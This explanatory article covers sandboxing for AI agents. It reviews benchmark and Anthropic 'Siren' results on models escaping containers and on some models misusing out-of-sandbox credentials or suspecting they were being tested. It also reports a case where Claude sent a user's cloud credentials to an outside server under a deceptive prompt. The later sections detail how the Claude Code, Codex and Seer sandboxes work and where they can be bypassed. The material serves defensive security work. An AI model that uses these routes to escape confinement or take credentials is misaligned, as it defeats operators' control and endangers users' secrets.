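Both escaped in 40% of attempts at difficulty level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Given their overall rates, they must have escaped in almost every attempt at levels 1 and 2. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the study, points out that such faults easily arise in developers' tools, improvised test systems and fast-changing prototypes. A container with one of these faults offers little protection against a capable model that tries to escape.

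Escape attempts were also cheap, with many costing about a dollar. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. An operator therefore can't conclude from a few failed low-budget attempts that a sandbox is safe. Marchand and colleagues add that the trend holds only for the scenarios taken together, so a model that fails to exploit a weakness at one budget may succeed at a larger one.

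The researchers repeated part of the test with a hint that named the weakness. Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard scenarios and used far fewer tokens, while GPT-5 did about as well as it had without the hint. This means that much of the difficulty for Opus 4.5 was in finding the weakness.

While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four unintended ways to escape. Two used default login details that were still active on the virtual machine. The researchers closed these routes and read the records of successful escapes to look for others. Even specialists building a test of container escape had left these openings by mistake. That may be a more useful warning for ordinary operators than the success rates, which come from weaknesses the researchers chose.

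### Later models

The first results went out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues updated the paper with results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts.

That is an easier standard than succeeding in every attempt. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, while the other three each failed 30 to 32 times. If each model made the planned 90 attempts, Mythos Preview escaped in about 84% of them and the others in about two thirds.

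The paper compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, although elsewhere it gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 49%. The 56% would match Opus 4.5 solving ten of the 18 scenarios at least once, which would make it the same measure as the 100%. However, the later models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, and larger token budgets had already raised success rates in the first round. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger budget, but probably not all of it, because no model in the first round escaped even once at levels 4 and 5.

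In the longer attempts, agents also failed in a new way, by crashing their own sandbox so that they could not continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47 to 65% of the other models' failures. Some crashes stopped only the container, while others stopped the whole virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues count them as failed escapes because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's work. The crashes make it hard to judge how much better the models could have done, and the researchers do not conclude that the models had reached their limit on the harder scenarios.

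### What the benchmark leaves out

Every scenario uses a publicly known weakness that the researchers introduced on purpose. The success rates therefore do not measure the chance that an agent would escape from a well-configured container on a fully updated host, or the risk in a monitored company network. However, Marchand and colleagues used a simple harness, and a better one with memory or web search might raise the rates.

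The benchmark also excludes attacks on the virtual machine itself, so it gives no escape rates for Firecracker or any other microVM, though it still supports the case for using one. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

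One model has now solved all the public scenarios, so they are of little use for comparing the strongest models. UK AISI also has a private set, partly to protect the integrity of its tests.

### Ability is different from tendency

SandboxEscapeBench measures a model's ability to escape, as how often it succeeds when asked to. An operator whose agent is repairing a program also needs to know how likely the model is to try without being asked. Ability and tendency can differ widely, since a model may be able to escape but almost never try, or may try often and fail.

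News reports can blur the distinction. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview left a restricted environment and reached the internet "without authorisation". It also mentions that the model was told to attempt an escape as part of the test, so the escape itself is evidence of ability.

Refusals can lower a model's score on a test of ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, far fewer than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they could not establish the cause. Refusals may also have contributed. In about 46% of GPT-5.2's attempts, they found language that resembled a refusal, often with a request for proof of permission, and in 92% of its failures the model stopped before its budget ran out. Its score may therefore understate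 what it could do if a user got past its refusals.

An agent's tendency to escape is harder to test than its ability to do so, because the evaluator has to create an opportunity without suggesting that the agent take it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misconduct as severe as that in its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a test in which the sandbox is misconfigured and the task cannot be solved within the rules. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also tests ability by asking unreleased models to try to escape its virtual machines, so that it can repair the weaknesses they find.

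### Siren: temptation without permission

In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test of AI agents' tendency to escape their sandboxes. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something helpful outside. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Each sandbox has a fault that is easy to find, so the result should depend much more on what the model chooses to do than on its skill.

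The tasks are ordinary system administration, and some cannot be completed from inside the sandbox. The bait may be a file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet. The prompts may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but Anthropic discarded any that gave permission to leave the sandbox. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a second, stronger sandbox surrounds the one being tested. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) lists Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines among the designs that Anthropic weakened.

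Four recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, "accessed, tried to access, or looked outside the sandbox" in 21 to 32% of scenarios, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). These figures are not rates of successful escape, because they include scenarios in which a model only looked around as well as those in which it took a password.

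Anthropic separately counted what it calls misaligned use, in which the model uses the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The four recent models did this in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, two earlier models. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it after concluding that its task permits this.

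These percentages don't estimate how often Claude leaves a sandbox in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting and switched off the safeguards that its products normally have. It also tested only its own models. In 67% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, and the two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The recent models may have behaved better because they suspected a test, or training may have produced both the suspicion and the better behavior. Anthropic could not tell which. It attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but this does not fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

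Anthropic also used Siren to measure the effect of written instructions, adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the prompt. The rules included a ban on using credentials unrelated to the task and a request to stop and report when something was missing. With these additions, the models went outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. Recent models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter, Clubic reports. Giving the models a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox, without those rules, lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

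When Anthropic combined the rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, which checks each command before it runs, misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. According to 杨, Anthropic still does not consider these measures a substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

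## Coding agents on a developer's machine: Claude Code and Codex

UK AISI can give every test a new container because nobody needs the container afterwards. A developer, by contrast, wants a coding agent to change a particular project, using the tools and settings already on their computer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore often run on that computer, where the harness has the developer's full access rights.

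Those rights extend far beyond the project. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) note in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series of findings from the company Pillar Security, that source code often sits close to login keys, cloud tokens, browser sessions and the right to publish packages. On the same machine, the agent also reads README files, bug reports and web pages written by strangers.

Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why ready-made isolation did not suit this work. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox, so users either approved nearly every command or let everything run. He considered three Windows features:

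- AppContainer isolates an application strongly, but only if its makers know beforehand what it will need. An agent may call Git, Python, a package manager or any other program.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, could run all of these, but it would not contain the developer's actual files and tools. Windows Home does not include it.
- Integrity labels could mark the project folder as a place for untrusted programs. Every untrusted program on the computer could then write there, not only Codex.

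Both companies instead leave the files in place and have the operating system restrict each command and every program it starts.

### What each operating system blocks

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. The harness starts a command under a profile, a set of rules about files, network connections and other resources. Claude Code's default rules let the command connect only to a local proxy, a program that forwards network traffic. Seatbelt also blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another, because a command could use them to launch a program outside the sandbox.

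On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a tool that builds namespaces like those of a container but needs no administrator rights. A sandboxed command can write only to permitted folders, and its network namespace has no connection to the outside. A seccomp filter can also block Unix sockets, the channels that programs on one machine use to communicate. Powerful services listen on these sockets, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the host. The filter is optional in Claude Code, so the sandbox can run without this protection.

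Codex used a different combination until recently. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (2025) found that Codex limited file access with Landlock and blocked the network with seccomp. Landlock is a Linux feature that attaches file rules to a running program without creating new namespaces. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default. In *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, Vaughan (2026) describes Landlock as a lighter but less comprehensive legacy option. Under either design, commands still use the host's kernel, as they would in a container.

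OpenAI had to assemble its Windows sandbox from several parts. Windows gives every running program a token that records whose rights it has. Codex creates an artificial identity, grants it write access to the project folder, and starts commands with a restricted token. This token contains a short list of identities, including the artificial one. Windows allows a write only if both the account and at least one identity on the list have permission.

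Blocking network access was harder. Wiesen's first version set environment variables that sent common network tools to a dead address, but a program that ignored the variables could still connect. Windows Firewall could not block only the agent's commands because it could not distinguish them from the developer's other programs. Codex now creates two extra Windows accounts to run the commands. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one account. Commands that may use the network run under the other, which has no such rules.

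This setup needs administrator rights, so OpenAI keeps the earlier method as a fallback. The new accounts could not read the developer's personal folder until the setup program gave them access. OpenAI therefore chose broad read access because it is useful, not because Windows required it.

### A package installation

Suppose a developer has switched on Claude Code's sandbox on a Linux computer and asks Claude to add a package to a JavaScript project. Claude requests the command "npm install", and the harness runs npm, JavaScript's usual package manager, inside the sandbox.

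To download the package, npm has to reach a registry, but its network namespace has no route there. Claude Code has set variables that direct npm to a proxy on the same computer, outside the sandbox. npm gives the proxy the registry's hostname, and the proxy checks it against an allowlist. The allowlist is empty at first, so the developer sees a prompt and can allow the host for this session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude instead attaches a list of hosts to the command. A separate model reviews both, and the permission expires when the command ends.

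The proxy then looks up the name's address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the developer's own machine, or to the address that provides cloud servers with their credentials. Otherwise an allowed name could give access to local services. Codex has an optional proxy with a similar check. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this check is only a best effort, because a name's address can change between the check and the connection.

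The file rules let npm write the package into the project folder, but not elsewhere in the developer's home folder unless the developer has added that location. Many packages contain a script that runs during installation, and the same limits apply to it. The installation script cannot change the scripts that Git runs automatically, even though they are inside the project folder.

The script can still read most files on the computer, including private keys, but it can send them only to hosts the proxy allows. The network limits in turn depend on the file limits. Anthropic points out that without file limits, code could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

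By default, the proxy trusts the hostname that a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code may be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden host as one to a permitted host. The proxy also cannot protect against a permitted service that has been compromised, because the allowlist then gives an attacker a route across the sandbox boundary (InfoQ, 2026).

Most database drivers ignore the environment variables that point to the proxy, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox either. Developers can exempt such commands from the sandbox to get them working, but the commands then run with the developer's full access and no proxy. If an exempted command takes instructions from a file in the project, Claude can edit that file first and so control what the command does outside the sandbox.

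### Using a credential without reading it

Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide. A developer can block a credential file or remove a token from the command's environment, but any tool that needs the credential then stops working. Anthropic offers a third option, called masking.

If the developer masks a GitHub token, the variable that normally holds the token holds a placeholder inside the sandbox. GitHub's command-line tool puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the token. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on to GitHub. The command can use the account, but the token never appears in the command or its log. Unless the developer restricts the replacement to GitHub's address, the proxy inserts the token in any request that contains the placeholder and is going to an allowed host.

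The proxy has to re-sign requests to Amazon's cloud with the real key. The client calculates each signature from the request's contents and the secret key, so replacing one string with another would leave the signature wrong. The proxy cannot re-sign some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, and these fail.

Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental. If the feature is off, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, and nothing leaks. A developer can also mask only the secret part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies it. A pattern that matches nothing is more dangerous, because Claude Code then leaves the whole file readable by default, including the real secret. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely.

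A stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere, but masking does not limit what the agent can do with the account. An injected instruction could still get the agent to run a command that deletes a repository, if the real token allows it. Masking also applies only to sandboxed shell commands, so Claude's separate file-reading tool could open the original credential file unless the developer adds a permission rule to block it.

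Both companies also run coding agents on their own servers, where they handle secrets differently. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the sandbox a credential with narrower rights. Codex's cloud version installs the project's dependencies with network access and any secrets the user has configured, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default.

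### What each product confines by default

The table compares the local versions, with Claude Code as of October 2026 and Codex as of May 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | off | on |
| Reading files | almost the whole computer, once the sandbox is on | almost the whole computer |
| Writing files | project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | project folder and temporary folders |
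| Network | no hosts at first; a prompt for each new one | off; a prompt for commands that need it |
| Windows without a Linux layer | no sandbox | its own sandbox |

The first row matters most because a developer who installs Claude Code and changes nothing has permission prompts but no sandbox. OpenAI applies the Codex sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, and Codex may start in a read-only mode until the developer trusts the folder. Codex's network default is also stricter, but if the developer turns on network access without the optional proxy, commands can connect to any public address.

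Claude Code's sandbox confines only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead. The file-reading tool can therefore still read a folder that the sandbox hides from shell commands, and the proxy's allowlist does not restrict the web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session, also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

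Anthropic therefore does not consider the command sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. A developer can instead run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, so that the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers are behind the same boundary as the shell commands. The sandbox runtime is the open-source package on which Anthropic built the command sandbox, and it is still a research preview.

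The wrapped process still has to write to Claude Code's settings folder. Unless the developer blocks the sensitive files there, a session can leave a hook that runs without a sandbox at the next ordinary launch. On Linux, the runtime lists the project files to protect only once, when it starts, so it does not protect a repository that the agent creates later.

Codex has a comparable exception for web searches, which work even when its commands have no network access. By default, the search tool reads pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. This reduces the agent's exposure to newly planted instructions, but OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

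### Fewer prompts, and how people answer them

Originally, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the developer for permission before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that the more requests they received, the less attention they paid to each one. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless.

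After Anthropic introduced the sandbox, permission prompts in its own product fell by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, so it does not show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The remaining prompts could still be more useful, because they are more likely to concern something outside the agreed limits.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. They must then notice trouble in time, which is harder when commands are more complex or several agents work at once.

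An approval also covers less than the approver may think. The blog Arrange Act Assert gives the example of a person who sees "npm install" and judges only that step, while the sandbox limits everything the installation goes on to run. Rules that check a command's text have the same problem. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a study that found ways around 69 to 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, depending on the kind of bypass. An operating system that blocks writes to a file blocks them however the command is written.

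User approval gives no protection when the attacker has deceived the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic remain effective in such a case. Claude Code's default sandbox would provide only the limit on traffic, because it lets commands read the credential file.

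Even with a sandbox, users still need to approve some commands, because some legitimate ones fail inside it. Claude may then ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In the default mode, the user decides, but if they have already allowed all commands that begin with a certain name, that rule also approves the rerun without asking again. A strict mode disables these reruns.

Both companies now let users have a model answer approval requests for them. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. In Codex, a reviewing agent examines only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as requests to leave the sandbox. It looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the review crashes or takes too long, the action does not run.

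### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code fails open by default, meaning that it runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing or the platform has no supported sandbox. An administrator can require it to exit instead. This is a real risk on Linux because recent versions of Ubuntu by default prevent bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs.

GitLab, a company whose platform hosts and tests code, had to make the same choice on servers. Its agents run as automated jobs, which GitLab wraps in Anthropic's sandbox runtime. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the job's container must have the runtime installed and allow it to create namespaces. If either condition isn't met, the job by default runs without the sandbox and logs a warning. The agent can then contact any address the server can reach, and the administrator's allowlist has no effect.

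Anthropic's runtime itself refuses to start if its settings file is empty or invalid, and it blocks the network if it finds no default file. GitLab added the fallback so that jobs would continue where the runtime could not work. A warning in the log is weak protection for an unattended job, because it may go unread until the agent has finished.

GitLab, which calls these agent jobs "flows", now offers a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". It makes a job fail if the sandbox cannot start. The owner of a top-level group or the administrator of a GitLab installation can turn it on, and individual projects cannot override it.

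The setting still cannot guarantee isolation in every project, because GitLab checks for a command with the runtime's name, and a project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls which program has that name. The setup script also runs before the sandbox starts, with the access tokens of the person who launched the job, as GitLab warns elsewhere. Anyone who can change the project's agent configuration can influence what runs with another person's credentials. GitLab recommends a firewall on the server for jobs without a sandbox. The firewall does not depend on the runtime, so it would also limit the setup script's connections.

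### Files that other programs trust

An agent's work may take effect outside its sandbox even if the sandbox starts correctly and enforces every rule. Cohen and colleagues describe a class of flaw in which the agent writes a file where it is allowed to, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acts on that file. Code editors constantly act on project files. They look for a project's Python interpreter, read its Git settings and load its list of tasks, and each of these steps can run a program with the developer's full access.

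In July 2026, Pillar published seven findings in four products: Codex, the code editor Cursor, and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

| Product | Weak point | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | its Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | fixed |
| Cursor | its Git extension acted on project data that the agent had written | fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | it ran hooks from settings in the project | fixed in version 3.0.0 |
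| Antigravity | the editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | agents could give work to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | fixed |
| Codex | it approved a command by its name and ignored risky options | fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | its Seatbelt profile permitted everything that it did not forbid | Google lowered the severity |

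Only the first four findings clearly show a host program trusting an agent's file. The others involve a powerful local service or incomplete rules. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit, since an attacker would first have to persuade the user to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the two findings, and Pillar lists no fix for either. Pillar sells a product that monitors developers' machines for such handoffs, so it benefits if they are seen as important, but the vendors' fixes support the technical findings.

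Claude Code had related flaws, though it is not among the affected products. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three cases in which code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest, a developer opened someone else's repository, and Claude Code immediately ran a hook from the repository's settings file. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it reads such settings.

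Codex and Claude Code also protect certain files inside the writable project folder. Codex makes the folders for Git and for agent settings read-only. Claude Code's list is longer and includes its own settings, the project's MCP configuration, shell startup files and the settings folders of two popular families of code editor. These lists block known routes, but neither includes a project's own Python interpreter, the kind of file involved in one of the Cursor findings. As a more general remedy, Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent wherever possible.

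Protected files cannot include the project's ordinary code, because the agent's job is to change that code. If a developer runs the agent's new test suite in a normal terminal, the tests run with the developer's full access. It is safer to run them in the sandbox or read the changes first.

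## Seer: letting an agent call chosen functions on a remote GPU

Claude Code and Codex let an agent write almost any command but limit what the command can reach. To protect a particular machine more strictly, an operator can keep the agent off it and offer a short list of functions to call instead. Seer does this for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally.

Seer is a small open-source library that rents its GPU machines from Modal, a cloud company. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, the team lists Arya Jakkli as the main author and four other contributors, and reports no outside funding so far. Few outsiders are likely to have tested Seer's security, so the argument for using it depends mainly on its design.

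### A notebook or a list of functions

In Seer's full sandbox, the agent works in a Jupyter notebook on the GPU machine. A notebook divides a program into cells that share one running Python process, so the agent can load a model once and then run many small experiments on it.

In Seer's example *Hidden Preference Investigation*, the agent receives a model with the neutral name "model_0", a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers trained to assume that its user is a woman. The agent asks the model questions, notices gendered answers and records the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. It subtracts the activations for one text from those for another to get a direction that may represent the user's gender. It then adds this direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, and checks whether the answers change.

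The scoped sandbox uses the same kind of rented machine but has no notebook, and the agent can call only the functions the researcher has marked with @expose.

### One call to Gemma 2 9B

The example in Seer's *Scoped Sandbox usage* starts with a script on the researcher's computer. The script specifies an A100 GPU, the Gemma model, three Python packages and a Hugging Face token. Seer starts the machine and downloads the model into storage that later runs can reuse.

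The researcher's file of functions, interface.py, runs on the GPU machine. It loads Gemma at the top, outside any function, so that calls don't have to wait for the model to load again. It then defines two exposed functions. One, get_model_info, returns the model's dimensions. The other, get_embedding, turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

The serve() command starts the RPC server and offers the functions either as a library or as MCP tools. The library is a Python module called model_tools, which the agent imports in its scripts. MCP tools appear in the tool list that the harness sends to the model, and the model can call them without writing a program.

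Suppose the agent chooses the library and calls get_embedding with the text "hello world". The module sends the function's name and the text to the server. On the GPU machine, the function splits the text into tokens and runs them through Gemma. It takes the last layer's output, which is one list of numbers for each token, and averages these lists into one. It then converts the result from the GPU's own data type to an ordinary list, because Seer requires replies to fit JSON, a plain text format for numbers, strings and lists. The reply looks like this, with invented values and most of the list left out:

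```json
{"embedding": [0.0132, -0.0871, 0.2045]}
```

The agent's script receives only this list. Gemma's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, stay on the GPU machine, along with the copy of the token that the machine used for the download.

### How much data one call can produce

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a hidden size of 3,584, according to Google's published configuration, meaning that each layer produces 3,584 numbers per token. An embedding therefore contains 3,584 numbers, however long the text is. Every layer's activations for a 1,000-token text come to 42 × 1,000 × 3,584, or about 150 million numbers. The JSON column below assumes 20 characters per number, which is typical when Python writes out 32-bit values in full.

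| Data | Numbers | 16 bits each | 32 bits each | As JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding | 3,584 | 7 KB | 14 KB | 72 KB |
| Last layer, 1,000 tokens | 3.6 million | 7 MB | 14 MB | 72 MB |
| All 42 layers, 1,000 tokens | 150.5 million | 301 MB | 602 MB | 3 GB |

An A100 can compute the activations in the last row in roughly a second. Sending them as JSON over a 100-megabit connection would take four minutes, and even the 16-bit version would take 24 seconds.

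An MCP tool's result normally goes straight into the limited context of the model that drives the agent, where a single embedding could take up around 30,000 tokens of digits that the model can hardly interpret. With the library, the reply goes instead to the agent's script, which can compare two embeddings and print one number.

It is better to do such comparisons on the GPU machine. An exposed function could take two texts and return how similar their activations are at each layer. It would return 42 numbers, less than a kilobyte, and the activations for two texts of 1,000 tokens would stay on the machine. Larger results can stay there too. One function might compute a steering direction and store it under a short name, and another might apply it by that name. Keeping the data on the machine also limits what a misled agent can copy.

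However, the researcher has to choose the summary beforehand, and it may leave out which word caused an effect, if it averages over all tokens, or where in the model the effect began, if it covers only the last layer.

### Experiments that a fixed list rules out

An agent limited to the two functions in the example could not repeat the study of the hidden preference. That study reads and changes activations at layer 15, but get_embedding returns only an average from the last layer. The agent also could not generate text with Gemma, because the example loads the model without the part that turns the last layer's output into next-token predictions.

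The researcher could add functions that generate an answer, read a chosen layer and steer the model. The agent might then suspect one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and need another function to test it. Each new function means stopping the run, editing interface.py and restarting the server. In a notebook, the agent could write the test itself within a minute.

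A fixed list is better for comparing how well different agents use the same interpretability technique, because every agent should have the same functions and none should be able to rewrite them.

### What the list protects, and what it leaves open

Seer describes its local mode as restricting the agent to the exposed functions. This is accurate for the GPU machine as long as the agent uses the interface, but the example's code leaves the agent much freer on the researcher's own computer.

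The example starts the agent with an empty MCP configuration, so the agent has no dedicated tool for calling Gemma. It has to import model_tools in Python instead, so the harness must let it run Python. Seer confirms that this Python runs locally. Unless something else confines it, a script that can import model_tools can also import other modules, open files and start programs with the researcher's permissions.

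The researcher's computer also holds several things that the interface was meant to keep from the agent:

- **Keys.** Seer's setup instructions put the Anthropic key in a file named .env in the project's main folder, along with the Hugging Face token if the model needs one. The token may therefore be only a few folders away from the agent's workspace. Seer's *Environment* describes secrets as values passed from this file, whereas Seer's *Environment API* describes them as the names of secrets stored with Modal. Storing the token only with Modal would avoid the local copy.
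- **The experiment's own files.** The workspace is a subfolder of the folder that contains interface.py. An agent could read a hidden model's real name there. If it could also edit the file, it could add a function, and Seer would run that function on the GPU machine at the next start. Pillar Security found the same kind of flaw in code editors that trusted files written by an agent.
- **The Modal login.** Seer needs one to rent the machine. Modal lets a program with a valid login attach to a running sandbox by its name or ID, and Seer itself can run shell commands inside a scoped sandbox. An agent that used the researcher's login could in principle bypass the function list and read the token and weights directly.

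The last weakness follows from the documented design, but nobody appears to have reported an agent exploiting it. Losing Gemma's weights would do little harm because anyone who accepts Google's terms can download them, but the same loss would be serious for a company studying an unreleased model.

The researcher can close these gaps in two ways. One is to offer the functions as MCP tools and switch off the harness's shell and file tools, since the agent would no longer need Python. Anthropic's software for building agents blocks any tool named in a deny rule, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Seer's standard command for starting an agent has no documented option for such rules, so the researcher would have to adapt the harness, which Seer's *Harness* describes as replaceable.

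The other way suits agents that need to process the replies in Python. Seer's tutorial mentions that an agent can work in a notebook and still call the scoped functions. If the notebook runs on another rented machine with no GPU and no secrets, the agent can run any code there without access to the researcher's files or direct access to Gemma. The shell and file tools on the researcher's computer must still be turned off.

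| Arrangement | Where the agent's Python runs | Access to the GPU machine | Access to the researcher's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notebook | GPU machine | any code | the harness's other tools, if left on |
| Functions as a library | researcher's computer | exposed functions, unless the agent uses the Modal login | everything the researcher can reach |
| Functions as MCP tools | nowhere, if the shell is off | exposed functions | the harness's other tools, if left on |
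| Library in a separate notebook | another rented machine | exposed functions | the harness's other tools, if left on |

The full notebook can thus protect the researcher's files better than the scoped sandbox does as documented. A researcher who worries mostly about private keys and documents might reasonably prefer the notebook, even though it sounds less restrictive.

The GPU machine also needs limits, because it runs packages written by strangers alongside the token. Modal's *Networking and security* describes how to restrict a sandbox to a list of permitted domains. Modal looks up each domain's address itself, so a program cannot give a permitted name and then connect to another address. But Modal does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot block uploads to a permitted site. Seer's documented options include no network setting, so the researcher would have to add one to Seer's code.

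### Functions that undo the restriction

A function that runs whatever code it receives would give the agent as much freedom as a notebook, and one of Seer's own examples comes close to this. In Seer's *Petri Harness*, an agent called the auditor tests another model for strange behaviour through six MCP tools. One of these creates an artificial tool for the tested model, using code that the auditor supplies. If the sandbox runs that code, the auditor can run whatever it wants in the same place as the key that pays for the tested model. This risk may be acceptable because it lets the auditor invent tools, and the machine has no GPU to protect. Another version of the example offers only five tools, none of which takes code. They set the tested model's instructions, send it a message, fetch its answer, return the conversation and start again.

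File paths are a less obvious danger. If a researcher adds a function that loads saved activations from any path the agent supplies and returns the contents, the agent can use it to read credentials or the model's weights. The function should instead accept a short name and look it up in a fixed table of permitted files.

Serialization, the conversion of data into a form that a program can store or send, can also give untrusted code a way to run. JSON can describe a list of numbers but not an action. Python's pickle format can save almost any Python object, and to do so it allows a file to contain instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. Python's documentation warns against loading pickled data from an untrusted source. If the RPC server unpickled the agent's arguments, the agent could run code on the GPU machine. If the local module unpickled replies, a malicious package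 on the GPU machine could run code on the researcher's computer.

JSON handles large arrays badly, as the 3 GB in the table shows, so researchers will be tempted to use pickle. A binary format that holds only numbers and their arrangement is just as compact for arrays and, unlike pickle, contains no instructions. Seer's documentation requires JSON for return values, and arguments also need a format that can't carry instructions.

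### Checks on each call

Even a harmless function can do damage when called with the wrong arguments. The documented get_embedding sets no limit on the length of a text. It also keeps the activations of every layer of Gemma, though it uses only those of the last. The example does not specify a precision for the weights. At 32 bits per number, the weights would take up about 36 of the 40 GB of memory that Seer gives for an A100, and the activations for a text of 8,000 tokens would need almost 5 GB more, so one long text could make the function fail.

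*RPC from sandbox to application*, a design note by the developer rst0070, addresses a related problem by putting the checks in the main application. Untrusted scripts in a sandbox need services from that application, such as a call to a language model, but can only request them by naming an entry in a register of permitted actions. Before acting on a request, the application finds the entry and checks the arguments against a declared format, along with conditions such as the user's remaining credit. A script cannot skip these checks because it has no other route to the application. The note reports no tests, and in Seer the untrusted code sits on the other side of the connection, but the same order of steps would work.

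For get_embedding, the server could reject non-string arguments and any text over 2,000 tokens. A quota of 500 calls would keep an agent stuck in a loop from occupying the GPU all night. Seer's one-hour default limit already caps the bill for a sandbox that someone forgets to shut down, but one slow call could still block the machine for most of that hour, so each call needs its own time limit.

The server should also log every call, along with its arguments, duration and reply size. Seer lets researchers add logging to the harness, but in the documented example the harness runs on the same computer as the agent's Python, so the agent might alter the log file. The agent cannot reach a log on the GPU machine unless it can use the Modal login.

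None of these checks measures the quality of an experiment. An agent that stays within every limit could still use up its quota on useless texts or draw a false conclusion from correct numbers.

### Goodfire's case for wider access

Seer grew out of a more permissive tool, a notebook server that the interpretability company Goodfire built for its research agent, Scribe. Goodfire released a basic version of the server, which lets an agent run any Python code through MCP and receive text, errors and images in return. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes direct notebook access as the biggest lesson from the company's work with such agents.

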